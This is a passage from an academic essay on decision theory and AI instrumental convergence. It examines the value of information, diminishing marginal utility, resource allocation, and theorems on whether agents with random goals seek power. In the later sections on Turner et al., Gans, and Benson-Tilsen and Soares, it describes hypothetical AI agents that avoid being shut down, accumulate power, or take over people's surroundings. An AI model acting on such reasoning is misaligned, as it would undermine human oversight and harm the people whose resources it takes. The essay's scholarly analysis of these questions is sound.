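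Good's theorem also fails for an agent that can't ignore what it learns. If an insurer required the grower to follow the forecast that is right 52 per cent of the time, she would have to pick after every storm warning, and her expected utility would fall from 64 to 62.88. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for a cautious agent that judges each plan by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities. Free information can lower this guaranteed value if the agent has to act on the signal, but not if the agent may still do what it would have done without it.

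Other people's reactions are another source of trouble. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Say that a buyer would pay up to $300,000 for a house, and that the owner would accept anything above $200,000. The buyer signs a contract to forfeit $100,000 if she pays more than $210,000, and shows it to the owner. At any higher price the house would now cost her more than it is worth to her, so the owner can sell for $210,000 or not at all. (This works only if the owner believes the contract and hasn't signed a similar one himself.)

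This example doesn't refute the option-set proof, because the proof assumes that what each option leads to stays the same. Here the contract changes what an offer of $210,000 leads to, since the owner accepts it when he would otherwise have refused and held out for more. The contract therefore gives the buyer an outcome she couldn't have had before, and neither of her two option sets contains the other.

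Information can do similar harm by changing what others will agree to. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces this point to Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 work. If a hundred householders insure one another against fire and a public test then shows whose house will burn, the other ninety-nine will withdraw, so before the test all hundred might prefer that nobody run it.

Gallow has an example, Pay for Ignorance, in which an agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning something. The agent wants only paperclips, and each is worth as much to it as the last. At stage 1 it can give up 90 of them or none, and at stage 2 it can give up 1 or none. The day before, a predictor who is never wrong studied the agent's program. If he foresaw that it would give up the single paperclip at stage 2, he awarded it 100 in advance. He will tell the agent what he predicted unless it gives up the 90. Since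 he is always right, there are four possible results:

| Given up at stage 1 | Given up at stage 2 | Net paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | −90 |

The agent follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it reaches stage 2 without knowing the prediction, it gives up the single paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it already has the 100. If it knows the prediction, giving up the paperclip provides no further evidence about the 100, so it keeps the paperclip. At stage 1 the agent foresees this and expects to end up with 0 paperclips if it learns the prediction and 9 if it gives up 90 to stay ignorant, so it gives up the 90.

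Good's theorem doesn't cover this case. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* lists conditions for the theorem that include act-state independence (the agent's act has no bearing on which state of the world it is in) and dynamic consistency (the agent later carries out the plan it now thinks best). Neither holds here, because the agent's act is evidence about the prediction, and learning the prediction would make the agent abandon its best plan. Gallow contrasts this agent with a resolute agent, which chooses a plan and sticks to it. The resolute agent would hear the prediction, give up one paperclip anyway and end with 99. An agent that could bind itself in advance would do the same.

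The decision tree includes the plan of learning the prediction and paying anyway. But the agent that buys ignorance can't rely on itself to carry it out, so it is in much the same position as the grower whose insurer makes her follow the forecast. The example also depends on the decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would bring about, so it would keep the last paperclip whether or not it knew the prediction, and would have no reason to pay for ignorance.

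Some goals depend on not having a particular option, so gaining that option can take another away, even when nobody else is involved. A sailor may want to cross the Atlantic with no means of calling for help. If a friend fits a satellite telephone to her boat and she can't remove it, she can leave it switched off, but she can no longer make the crossing she wanted. Similarly, a reader may want to reach the last chapter of a murder mystery without knowing who the murderer is. So in grand-world decisions, where no two acts share an outcome, a larger menu may not contain everything of value in a smaller one.

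Tarsney accepts that if agents can have preferences like these about their own acts, no one could be certain that an agent would choose the more powerful position. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so agents might still favour power on balance. Even if so, this would be a tendency among many agents rather than a preference that holds for every utility function.

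Even an agent that cares only about outcomes will seldom choose between sets of options where one contains the other. Tarsney says that most real choices, and perhaps all, involve trade-offs, because each act rules out something that another would have allowed. He defends the theorem as an idealisation, comparing it to results about infinitely repeated games, which are informative although no real game goes on forever.

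### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

The option-set proof compares having more resources with having fewer, so it doesn't settle whether it is rational to work for more. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Like Thorstad, he separates the claim that resources would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. People who say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either, and he accuses them of defending the first claim while relying on the second.

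A resource can be useful to have but not worth the time it takes to acquire. For example, a machine that renders 1,000 frames of film an hour has 15 hours left. A second computer would double its speed, but building one would take 10 hours, during which the machine couldn't render. If someone gave it the computer now, it would finish 30,000 frames instead of 15,000. If it built the computer itself, it would have only 5 hours left for rendering and would finish 10,000. With 40 hours left, building the computer would raise the total from 40,000 frames to 60,000.

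Defenders of convergence sometimes reply that a far more capable agent could acquire resources with much smaller drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. The objection holds for an agent that hates to interrupt its work. But greater skill also shortens the interruption. If the rendering machine could build the second computer in one hour, it would finish 28,000 frames in its 15 hours, and building would be the better choice.

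Bostrom applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale. He argues that an agent able to build a self-copying probe could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with only one successful launch, so the expansion might be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. Greater ability makes acquiring resources worthwhile for more goals, but not for all of them. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spent gathering resources would delay the delivery.

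### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin raises a more basic objection, that the convergence argument needs an account of what it is for an action to promote a goal. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. He argues that neither of the main accounts of promotion implies that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

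On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but the baseline is hard to choose. If it is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet an applicant who is sure of a job as long as he doesn't pester the department promotes his goal by doing nothing. If the baseline is the chance of success just before the act, the account gives odd results for people who were already likely to succeed. Sharadin imagines an academic who will probably publish regularly and so has a 91 per cent chance of tenure. Publishing only occasionally would give him a 75 per cent chance, so publishing occasionally would count as working against his goal, even though never publishing would leave him with almost no chance.

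Sharadin favours a contrastive account of promotion, in which an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this account, acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none. That is alarming only if agents often have to choose between those two extremes, and he remarks that a guaranteed basic income would spare them the choice. It would be alarming if acquiring extreme rather than moderate levels also promoted almost any goal, but it doesn't. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without the million.

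The other account measures promotion by fit, or how closely the world matches the goal's content. Getting an extra dollar doesn't bring the world closer to one in which the gum buyer has gum, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal. The account seems too narrow to settle the matter, because it excludes many ordinary means, such as buying a ticket to San Francisco, which brings a traveller no closer to being there until she sets off. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which brings back the need for a contrast.

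The best reply is to drop the idea of promotion. A decision theorist can compare the expected utilities of whole acts, including their costs, without first deciding which acts promote which goals. The option-set proof already compares one set with another, and it applies to the comparison between extreme and moderate resources. If both are free and the agent can leave the surplus unused, no agent that cares only about results will prefer the moderate amount. The gum buyer is indifferent to the extra money, so he prefers it only weakly, though he might want a little of it in case he drops his dollar or the price has gone up. The person who wants to be middle class cares about what she owns, so free disposal fails for her unless she can give the surplus away and still count as middle class.

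This reply saves the proof, but it doesn't show that most agents will seek extreme resources. More resources might always help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi. Sharadin argues that even then, pursuing extreme levels is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in more damaging ways. Suppose an agent can either take 10 units of a resource for certain or try for 1,000, with a 5 per cent chance of success and nothing if it fails. If it values 1,000 units 100 times as much as 10, trying for 1,000 has five times the expected utility of taking the 10. If it values them only three times as much, trying has less than a sixth as much expected utility, so the agent will take the 10.

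## Must extra units be worth less and less?

An agent choosing between a guaranteed 10 units of a resource and a small chance of 1,000 has to know how much the later units are worth compared with the earlier ones. Gossen and Jevons based their law of diminishing value on satiation, because the tenth slice of bread gives less enjoyment than the first. But satiation is a fact about people, and a machine that makes paperclips may never reach a point where it values another paperclip less. The Austrian school of economists, who followed Carl Menger's work in Vienna in the 1870s, argued for the same law without relying on enjoyment. If they were right, it would apply to anything that uses means to reach ends.

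### Ranking the uses of a thing

Menger imagined an isolated farmer who has more than two hundred bushels of wheat after a rich harvest. The farmer keeps some of it to feed his family until the next harvest, some more to keep them healthy, and some for seed. He uses the rest to make beer and whiskey, fatten his cattle and, last of all, feed his pets. If mice eat one bushel, the pets get less and nothing else changes. So he values any one bushel no more than those he feeds his pets, even though his family needs some of the wheat to survive. After a poor harvest he would have no wheat for pets, cattle or whiskey, and losing a bushel would leave him with less seed.

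The same reasoning explains why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, which had puzzled economists since Adam Smith. People choose whether to buy one more bucket of water, not between all the world's water and all its diamonds. Where water is plentiful, the extra bucket goes to a trivial use.

McCulloch points out in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use and of Ordinal Marginal Utility* (1977) that only two of the farmer's six uses involve eating more of the same bread. The rest of the argument depends on how the farmer chooses, whatever his appetite. Ludwig von Mises, a later Austrian, therefore called the law "formal and aprioristic" and said it did not depend on any experience. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, his follower Murray Rothbard tried to derive the law just from the fact that people act, using scarce means for the ends they rank highest.

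Rothbard supposes that a man has six interchangeable horses and ranks ten uses for a horse. He puts the horses to the top six uses. If he loses a horse, he gives up the sixth use, pleasure riding, whichever horse he loses. If he loses the one that pulled the wagon, he replaces it with the one he rode for pleasure. A horse is therefore worth the sixth-ranked use to a man with six horses and the fourth-ranked use to a man with four. Rothbard concludes that the value of each additional unit falls "for all human actions", whatever the size of the unit.

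McCulloch finds two assumptions here that the early Austrians never stated. The first is that the agent ranks whole sets of uses. This is needed because a ranking of single uses doesn't settle what to do with two horses. The second, additivity, is that the ranking of two sets depends only on the uses they don't share. If the agent prefers riding to racing, it must also prefer riding and ploughing to racing and ploughing.

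Additivity can easily fail. Say that a farmer could use a sack of grain to bake bread, to sow a field, or to feed the ox that ploughs it. Neither sowing nor ploughing is much use without the other. With one sack he bakes bread, but with two he sows and feeds the ox. The second sack gets him a harvest instead of a few loaves, so it may well be worth more than the first. McCulloch would probably treat the harvest as a single want that takes two sacks, since he thinks people's ultimate wants are unrelated and interact only through the technology for satisfying them. Treating it that way preserves additivity, but he grants that when a want needs two units, the second can be worth more than the first.

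### The fourth egg

Rothbard considered a case like this, in which a man needs four eggs to bake a cake. *Mises Daily*, another of the institute's publications, gives a version in which Joe would most like to feed his family with cake. Failing that, he would scramble an egg for his daughter, then one for his wife, one for himself and one for the dog. With three eggs he can feed three people scrambled egg, and with four he can bake the cake. If they all love cake, the fourth egg seems to be worth more than the third.

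Rothbard replied in *Man, Economy, and State* that the law applies only to equally serviceable units. If a cake needs four eggs, the fourth egg makes the cake possible and the first doesn't, so on his view they are not units of the same good. He holds that the economist should treat four eggs as one unit when the eggs are for a cake.

The economist David Friedman rejects this reply. His *Critique of a Version of Austrian Economics* gives the example of car tyres. A fourth tyre is worth more than a third, because a car with three is not much better than a car with two. He says Rothbard's proof works as long as each unit serves a different and unrelated purpose, but fails when earlier units make new uses possible for later ones. He also points out that Rothbard's reply would exclude ordinary cases of diminishing value along with the counterexamples. A second glass of water is less serviceable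 than the first because the first has already quenched the drinker's thirst, so if a difference in service makes a different good, the two glasses aren't units of the same good either.

Rothbard's example of two horses also counts against him. He treated Seabiscuit and Man o' War as units of one supply because their owner could swap them between jobs. By that test, each of a cook's four eggs is also a unit, since she can swap them and any one could be the egg that completes the cake.

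The economist can't fix the unit once and for all either. If the cook also has a recipe for a wedding cake that takes eight eggs, counting in fours no longer works, because the second four may be worth more than the first. To say what counts as a unit, an observer has to learn the cook's recipes, and once she knows them she no longer needs the law to work out what the cook would pay for the next egg. Friedman makes the same objection to Rothbard's claim that money must have diminishing marginal utility. If the best use of a man's money is to buy eggs for a four-egg cake, the money that buys the fourth egg is worth more to him than the money that bought the third.

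Some of the disagreement is about words. The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether Austrians think that textbook problems with increasing marginal utility are logically impossible. An article in Mises Wire answers that the Austrian concept of marginal utility is quite different from the textbook one, and applies only to discrete units of a homogeneous stock. This makes the law of diminishing marginal utility harder to refute, but it also means that we can't use the law to work out how much an agent with three eggs would give for a fourth.

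The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a further difficulty about units in *On Austrian methodology* (1977). A man's six horses count as six units of one good, rather than six different goods, only if he doesn't care which of them he has. But Mises and Rothbard held that action can never reveal indifference, because anyone who takes one thing and leaves another shows that he prefers what he took. Nozick concluded that without indifference "we have no way to state the law of (diminishing) marginal utility". *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference*, a defence of the Austrian view, calls this Nozick's one challenging criticism, and Wysocki (2021) describes the debate that followed as still inconclusive.

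*A Note on Nozick's Problem* (2011) proposes solving the problem by putting the indifference into the description of the options. A shopper who takes the nearer of two identical packs of butter prefers having a pack to going without. She doesn't choose between the two packs, so her action needn't show a preference between them. According to the note, defining a stock of a good still requires referring to indifference.

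Caplan (1999), in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, thinks the Austrians had no reason to deny indifference. He is often indifferent between colours of clothes and wouldn't mind tossing a coin to choose. Someone watching him buy a green sweater can't tell whether he preferred it to the blue one or didn't care. Mises and Rothbard both rejected the idea that economists should consider only observable behaviour, so Caplan doesn't see why they insisted that every preference must show up in a choice. His argument lets the Austrians treat goods as interchangeable units, but it doesn't repair their proof that extra units are worth less, because a cook who is indifferent between her eggs may still value the fourth more than the third.

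### What a ranking of amounts leaves out

The Austrian argument concerns things that have uses, so it doesn't apply to a final good. For an agent whose only final good is paperclips, whether extra paperclips are worth less and less depends on the utility function itself.

Suppose an agent always prefers more paperclips, and we represent its preferences by assigning √x to x paperclips. The first three paperclips then add 1, 0.41 and 0.32, so marginal utility falls. But x² ranks the amounts in the same order, and under x² they add 1, 3 and 5, so marginal utility rises. If the numbers only rank amounts, both functions describe the same agent, and whether its marginal utility falls depends on which function we choose.

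Economists call utility ordinal when only the order of the numbers assigned to options matters, and cardinal when the sizes of the gaps between them matter too. Rothbard accused mainstream economists of assuming cardinal utility whenever they used a utility function. Caplan replies that when these economists assign 8 to one bundle and 7 to another, they mean only that the agent prefers the first. John Hicks, who helped to make consumer theory ordinal in the 1930s, accepted that diminishing marginal utility has no exact meaning in such a theory.

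McCulloch thinks Hicks gave up too soon, because the Austrians never defined marginal utility as a difference between two totals. They identified the want that depended on the last unit and asked how highly the agent ranked it. McCulloch illustrates this by ranking all sixteen combinations of four wants, *a* to *d*, from 0 (no wants satisfied) to 15 (all four).

| Units | Wants satisfied | Rank of that set | Want that depends on the last unit | Rank of that want |
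|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 5 | *a* | 5 |
| 2 | *a*, *b* | 11 | *b* | 3 |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 14 | *c* | 2 |
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 15 | *d* | 1 |

The last column falls, and it still falls (25, 9, 4, 1) if we square every rank in McCulloch's list. Subtracting each total from the next would give 5, 6, 3 and 1, which rises before it falls, but these differences are meaningless because the ranks aren't quantities.

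A ranking can be additive even if it can't be produced by giving each want a number and adding the numbers up. The statistician Bruno de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that suitable numbers always exist, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample ten years later. McCulloch gives another, with five wants. The agent prefers *b* and *e* to *c* and *d*, prefers *b* and *c* to *a* and *e*, prefers *c* and *e* to *b* alone, and prefers *a* and *d* to *b*, *c* and *e* together. If each set were worth the sum of its members' numbers, adding the four inequalities would make *a* + 2*b* + 2*c* + *d* + 2*e* greater than itself.

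So the Austrian law can have content without cardinal utility, provided the agent's wants are separate and one unit satisfies each. That content comes from ranking sets of wants, which contains far more information than ranking amounts. An agent that simply likes paperclips has no sets of wants to rank.

Hicks replaced diminishing marginal utility with the diminishing marginal rate of substitution. The more eggs a shopper has relative to apples, the fewer apples she will give up for another egg. Suppose she judges a basket by multiplying the number of eggs by the number of apples. She is indifferent between 2 eggs with 6 apples, 3 with 4, 4 with 3, and 6 with 2. She would give two apples for her third egg, one for her fourth, and one for the fifth and sixth together. These trades stay the same if we square the product or take its square root, although the marginal utility of eggs rises when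 we square it and falls when we take the root.

The new principle has an exact meaning for ordinal preferences, but rationality doesn't require it. A rational traveller who hates packing may prefer two weeks in either Rome or Oslo to a week in each. Hicks knew that his principle must hold at least some of the time, and said that economics needed it to hold more generally. Shoppers' records can't prove that it does, because Sydney Afriat showed that any finite set of consistent purchases at given prices fits some utility function that obeys the principle.

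### Curvature and risk

The gaps between numbers have meaning in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility functions, because these functions represent choices among gambles. An agent's choices fix its utility function except for the zero point and the size of the unit, much as with a temperature scale. Doubling every number or adding 7 to all of them still represents the same choices among gambles, but replacing √x with x² doesn't.

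Suppose an agent must choose between 50 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 100 or none. If its utility function is √x, where x is the number of paperclips, the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and the certain 50 has a utility of about 7.1, so it takes the 50. If its utility function is x², the coin toss has an expected utility of 5,000 and the certain 50 has a utility of only 2,500, so it tosses the coin. Agents with either utility function prefer more paperclips to fewer, and they would make the same choice whenever no risk was involved.

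Economists call an agent risk averse if it prefers a certain amount to any gamble with the same average. This is the same thing as diminishing marginal utility, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. For instance, an agent prefers 1 paperclip for certain to an even chance of 0 or 2 if and only if

U(1) > ½U(0) + ½U(2)

and doubling both sides and rearranging turns this into

U(1) − U(0) > U(2) − U(1)

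The left side is the value of the first paperclip and the right side is the value of the second. So saying that an agent has diminishing marginal utility for paperclips only describes its caution about them again, without explaining it. A person might refuse the coin toss because the last 50 paperclips would hardly please her or because she hates to lose, and the curve would look the same either way.

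The axioms of expected utility allow both curves, a straight line, and any combination of these. They don't even make caution more likely than recklessness unless we add a probability distribution over goals. So rationality doesn't imply that final goods have diminishing marginal value.

### Diminishing returns from putting the best use first

When the units are means, we can recover much of the Austrians' conclusion by replacing their ranks with von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers. Suppose an agent has three possible uses for a machine, worth 10, 6 and 3. Each use takes one machine, and none affects the value of the others. The agent puts its first machine to the use worth 10, its second to the use worth 6, and its third to the use worth 3. One, two and three machines are therefore worth 10, 16 and 19 in total, and a fourth adds nothing.

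The argument works for any list of separate uses, because the best *n* uses are always the best *n* − 1 plus the next best. The agent's final goal doesn't matter, since the numbers could measure progress towards curing diseases or towards covering the moon with paperclips. The value added needn't fall at every step. If all three uses were worth 10, each machine would add 10 until the uses ran out, and if an agent had endlessly many equally good uses, its returns would never fall.

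The argument fails when a project needs several units at once. Suppose one project needs 1 machine and is worth 4, another needs 3 machines and is worth 30, and neither is worth anything until it has all its machines.

| Machines | Best plan | Total value | Added by the last machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small project | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Small project | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Large project | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | Both projects | 34 | 4 |

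This agent has no unusual tastes, and it always puts its machines to the best available use. But an observer who saw it gain nothing from its second machine might wrongly conclude that it would value a third even less.

### How a gamble fills the gap

An agent with one machine could do better by gambling. If someone offers it a fair bet, it can stake its machine for a one-in-three chance of having three, which is enough for the large project. That chance is worth ⅓ × 30 = 10, and the small project is worth only 4, so the agent takes the bet. With two machines, it can stake both for a two-in-three chance of having three, which is worth 20. One, two, three and four machines are now worth 10, 20, 30 and 34. The machines add 10, 10, 10 and 4 in turn, so none adds more than the one before it.

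Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used this kind of reasoning in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948) to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that each extra dollar of income adds less utility than the last at low incomes, more in a middle range, and less again at high incomes. Someone with an income near the middle range would pay for a small chance of a large gain and also pay to avoid a large loss.

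In *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?* (1965), Ng Yew-Kwang suggested that the steep part arises because some worthwhile purchases are indivisible. A family can't buy a third of a house or a third of a university degree. They may buy lottery tickets because a small saving is little use to them, while a prize would pay for the degree. On this account, the steep part needn't reflect any liking for risk.

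The family could also save. Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott argued in *The Marginal Utility of Income Does Not Increase* (1980) that people who can save and borrow don't need Friedman and Savage's gambles. Suppose our agent receives one unit of machine-time a month, instead of machines, and can carry unused time forward. It can do each project at most once a month and doesn't mind waiting. If it saves up for the large project, it gets 30 every three months, or 10 a month. With two units a month, it can do the large project in two months out of three, for an average of 20. With three units it gets 30, and with four it gets 34. Saving gives the agent the same figures as gambling, without the risk.

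Both remedies depend on the agent's surroundings. If a bookmaker keeps a tenth of the stakes, betting one machine gives a 0.3 chance of the large project and betting two gives a 0.6 chance, so one to four machines are worth 9, 18, 30 and 34. The third machine adds 12, more than either of the first two. If there is no bookmaker, and the agent can't save, borrow, rent or share, the machines again add 4, 0, 26 and 4. McCulloch suggests that lumps in individual choices can become insignificant in the combined behaviour of many people, so an economist might safely assume diminishing value for a whole market even if it fails for many of the buyers.

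### The general condition

Mathematicians call a function concave if its graph never passes below a straight line drawn between two of its points. If the value of a resource is concave, no unit adds more than the unit before it. They call a set convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Let f(x) be the value of a plan x, and let V(r) be the value of the best plan that an agent can carry out with r units of a resource:

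V(r) = max f(x), over all plans x that are possible with r units

V is concave if f is concave and the set of possible pairs (x, r) is convex. To see why, take the best plan for 1 unit and the best plan for 3. Since the set of pairs is convex, an agent with 2 units can carry out a half-and-half mixture of these plans. Since f is concave, the mixture is worth at least the average of the two. Therefore

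V(2) ≥ ½V(1) + ½V(3)

so the third unit adds no more than the second. The same argument covers any other pair of amounts.

The machines fail the test because half of a three-machine project isn't possible. Economies of scale can also cause a failure, even when the agent can divide its output as finely as it likes. Suppose r linked computers can render any number of frames a minute up to r². One computer can render 1 frame and three can render 9, but two can render only 4, which is less than 5, the average of 1 and 9. The first computer adds 1 frame, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5.

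Fair gambles make the set convex automatically. An agent with 2 units can toss a coin for 1 or 3 and then follow the best plan for whatever it gets, and the expected utility of doing this is exactly the average of V(1) and V(3). So resources have a concave value for any agent that maximises expected utility, cares only about results and can find a fair bet of any size up to some limit. This holds whatever its utility function is. Even an agent that assigns x² to x paperclips fits the pattern. If the largest prize on offer is 100 paperclips, it will stake one paperclip on a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100, worth 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100, and stake two on a two-in-a-hundred chance, worth 200. (With no largest prize it would always want longer odds, and no bet would be best.)

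This may be the closest thing to a law of diminishing value that covers every goal. But it covers every goal only because it assumes a generous bookmaker, and it allows extra units to be worth as much as earlier ones. In the x² case, each paperclip up to the hundredth is worth exactly as much as the one before, and the agent would rather gamble than keep what it has.

### Balancing resources

Omohundro claimed that self-improving machines would divide their physical and computational resources according to a universal principle, which the abstract of his 2007 Stanford talk, *Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, calls the "Resource Balance Principle". An agent should share out a resource so that a little more of it would add the same expected utility wherever it went. If one part of the agent would gain more from a unit than another part would lose by giving it up, the agent should move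 the unit.

Suppose a machine has four blocks of memory to divide between predicting the weather and planning its route. Successive blocks are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 in prediction, and 8, 5, 2 and 1 in planning. If prediction has three blocks and planning has one, the total is 10 + 6 + 3 + 8 = 27. Moving a block from prediction to planning loses 3 and gains 5, which raises the total to 29. Any further move would lose more than it gained, so the machine should stop there. The last block is then worth 6 in prediction and 5 in planning. These values can't match exactly with blocks this large, but they would come closer if the machine could divide its memory more finely.

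This reasoning doesn't require any particular final goal, but it depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the agent has 10 units to divide between two projects, each of which yields the square of what it receives. Giving 5 to each equalizes their marginal returns but yields 25 + 25 = 50, the lowest total of any division. Giving all 10 to one project yields 100. Equalizing marginal returns guarantees the best division only when the total yield is a concave function of how the agent divides the resource, and even then the agent may do best to give a weak project nothing.

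Diminishing returns can also mislead an observer about what an agent ultimately wants. Consider a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, so that the millionth is worth as much to it as the first. It uses its first unit of energy on the richest iron ore and makes 1,000 paperclips. The second unit goes to poorer ore and yields 600, and the third yields 300. The machine is indifferent between 500 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 1,000 or none. But it prefers 2 units of energy for certain to a coin toss for 1 or 3, because 2 units yield 1,600 paperclips and the coin toss yields an average of ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1,900 = 1,450. An observer who saw only the choice about energy might think that the machine had nearly enough paperclips, but it chose the 2 units because it was running out of good ore.

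Falling returns alone don't give such a machine a reason to stop. The third unit of energy still adds 300 paperclips, so the machine takes it if energy is free. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) models the extreme case, in which an AI devoted to paperclips accumulates power until nothing is left for any other use. He finds conditions under which this could happen, but also finds that with some designs for self-improvement the AI may hold back from developing the means to gain power. In that case, the AI holds back because those means are dangerous, even though it still values extra paperclips as much as before.

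When a machine has to give something up to acquire energy, how much it acquires depends on how quickly the returns fall. Suppose it gives up one paperclip for each unit of energy. If the yield halves with every unit (1,000, 500, 250 and so on), the tenth unit yields about two paperclips and the eleventh slightly less than one, so the machine stops at 10 units. If the *n*th unit yields 1,000 ÷ *n* paperclips, it stops at about 1,000 units.

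## What agents with randomly drawn goals tend to choose

To predict how much energy a paperclip machine will take, an observer must know what the machine wants and how quickly its returns from extra energy fall. Without this knowledge, she can't make a prediction that holds for every goal the machine might have, but she may still be able to work out which choice most goals would favour. If nine in ten possible goals would lead the machine to take another unit of energy, she should bet that it will, even though a machine with one of the other goals would be just as rational.

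### Turning ignorance into probabilities

The observer can weigh possible goals against one another by treating the unknown goal as random. If she has no idea whether the agent would rather fill its disk with protein models or prime numbers, she should consider the two preferences equally likely.

Gallow makes this precise with three conditions on the utilities of the possible worlds. The observer expects the same utility, μ, from every world. Each world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. And learning the utilities of some worlds gives her no information about the others. Rolling a fair die once for each world would meet all three conditions: the average roll is 3.5, a 6 is as likely as a 1, and one roll has no bearing on the next. (Gallow also assumes that ties have no chance of occurring, which would take a die with infinitely many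 faces.)

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions, namely that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same numbers rearranged, that no range of assignments is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities needn't be independent. An agent might be satisfied with nearly everything or with almost nothing, as long as the observer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be the exceptions.

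Nobody builds machines by drawing their goals at random. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a goal nobody designed would be randomly drawn, but he thinks it is fair to worry that training an agent for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task.

### One ending on the left, three on the right

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) applied the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. They asked which actions would be best for most reward functions.

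Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, A, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others, B, C and D. Once it reaches an end state it stays there forever, and it wants the highest possible average reward over time, so rewards along the way don't matter. It will go left only if A has the highest reward of the four. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4.

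Turner and colleagues' own argument doesn't depend on how the rewards are drawn. Say that A gives a reward of 9, B gives 5, C gives 2 and D gives 1, so the agent goes left. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes the agent go right. The same swap turns every reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So at least as many arrangements of a given set of rewards must favour the right as the left. Here, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour the right, because we could also have swapped A with C or D.

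The argument requires the right branch to contain a copy of the left one, meaning that relabelling the states must turn everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. The agent must also be patient. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares just the first state on each branch, and with independent draws it is equally likely to go either way, however many endings lie beyond. The agent must also make the later choice itself. If a die roll determined whether it reached B, C or D, the right branch would be worth only the average of their rewards. With a symmetrical distribution, A would be as likely to exceed that average as to fall below it, so the agent would be equally likely to choose either branch.

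The theorem applies to survival because designers often represent shutdown as an end state. If an agent can reach a thousand end states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are drawn independently, shutdown has a one in a thousand chance of being the best. Turner and colleagues use the example of the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the scoring, the best policy will usually avoid being eaten straight away, because a living player can still reach thousands of other endings.

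The agent's tendency to avoid being switched off doesn't come from any special dislike of being off. By the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to stay forever in any particular spot, such as the exact centre of a room. It can still pass through the centre on its way elsewhere, but it can't come back from being switched off, so it has to avoid that state altogether.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an agent stuck in one end state can expect a reward of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3. They also describe an environment in which gaining power in this sense is not optimal for most reward functions. Their theorems cover only optimal agents in finite environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions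 to generalise, and later work extended the counting argument to retargetable procedures, which needn't be optimal.

An earlier model dealt with resources directly and did not use random goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divided the universe into regions and defined the agent's utility as the sum of its utilities for each region's final state. The agent can gather resources in one region and use them in another. Suppose it cares about a factory and is indifferent to a desert. Covering the desert with solar panels takes 100 units of energy and eventually returns 150. The paper calls such a plan a "cheap lunch" because it eventually returns all the resources it uses. It proves that adding such a plan never lowers the agent's utility, provided the agent can spare the resources in the meantime. If the factory can use the extra 50 units, the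 agent strictly prefers to build the panels.

They conclude that a powerful agent will leave people's surroundings alone only if it values their condition for its own sake, and that it will trade with others only while trade yields more than force. Their argument is the option-set proof with locations added, and it has the same weakness. The model assigns utility only to final states, so it leaves out any agent that cares how it got its energy.

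### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow proves (Proposition 3) that in a one-off decision, a random goal is as likely to make act A better than act B as to make B better than A. This holds for any two acts, whatever the agent believes they would lead to.

Gallow's proof uses some probability theory, but a symmetry argument gives the same result. Reflecting each of a goal's utilities around μ turns a world worth μ + 3 into one worth μ − 3. If the original goal favours A by some margin, the reflected goal favours B by the same margin. Gallow's conditions make the two goals equally probable, so a randomly drawn goal is as likely to favour A as B.

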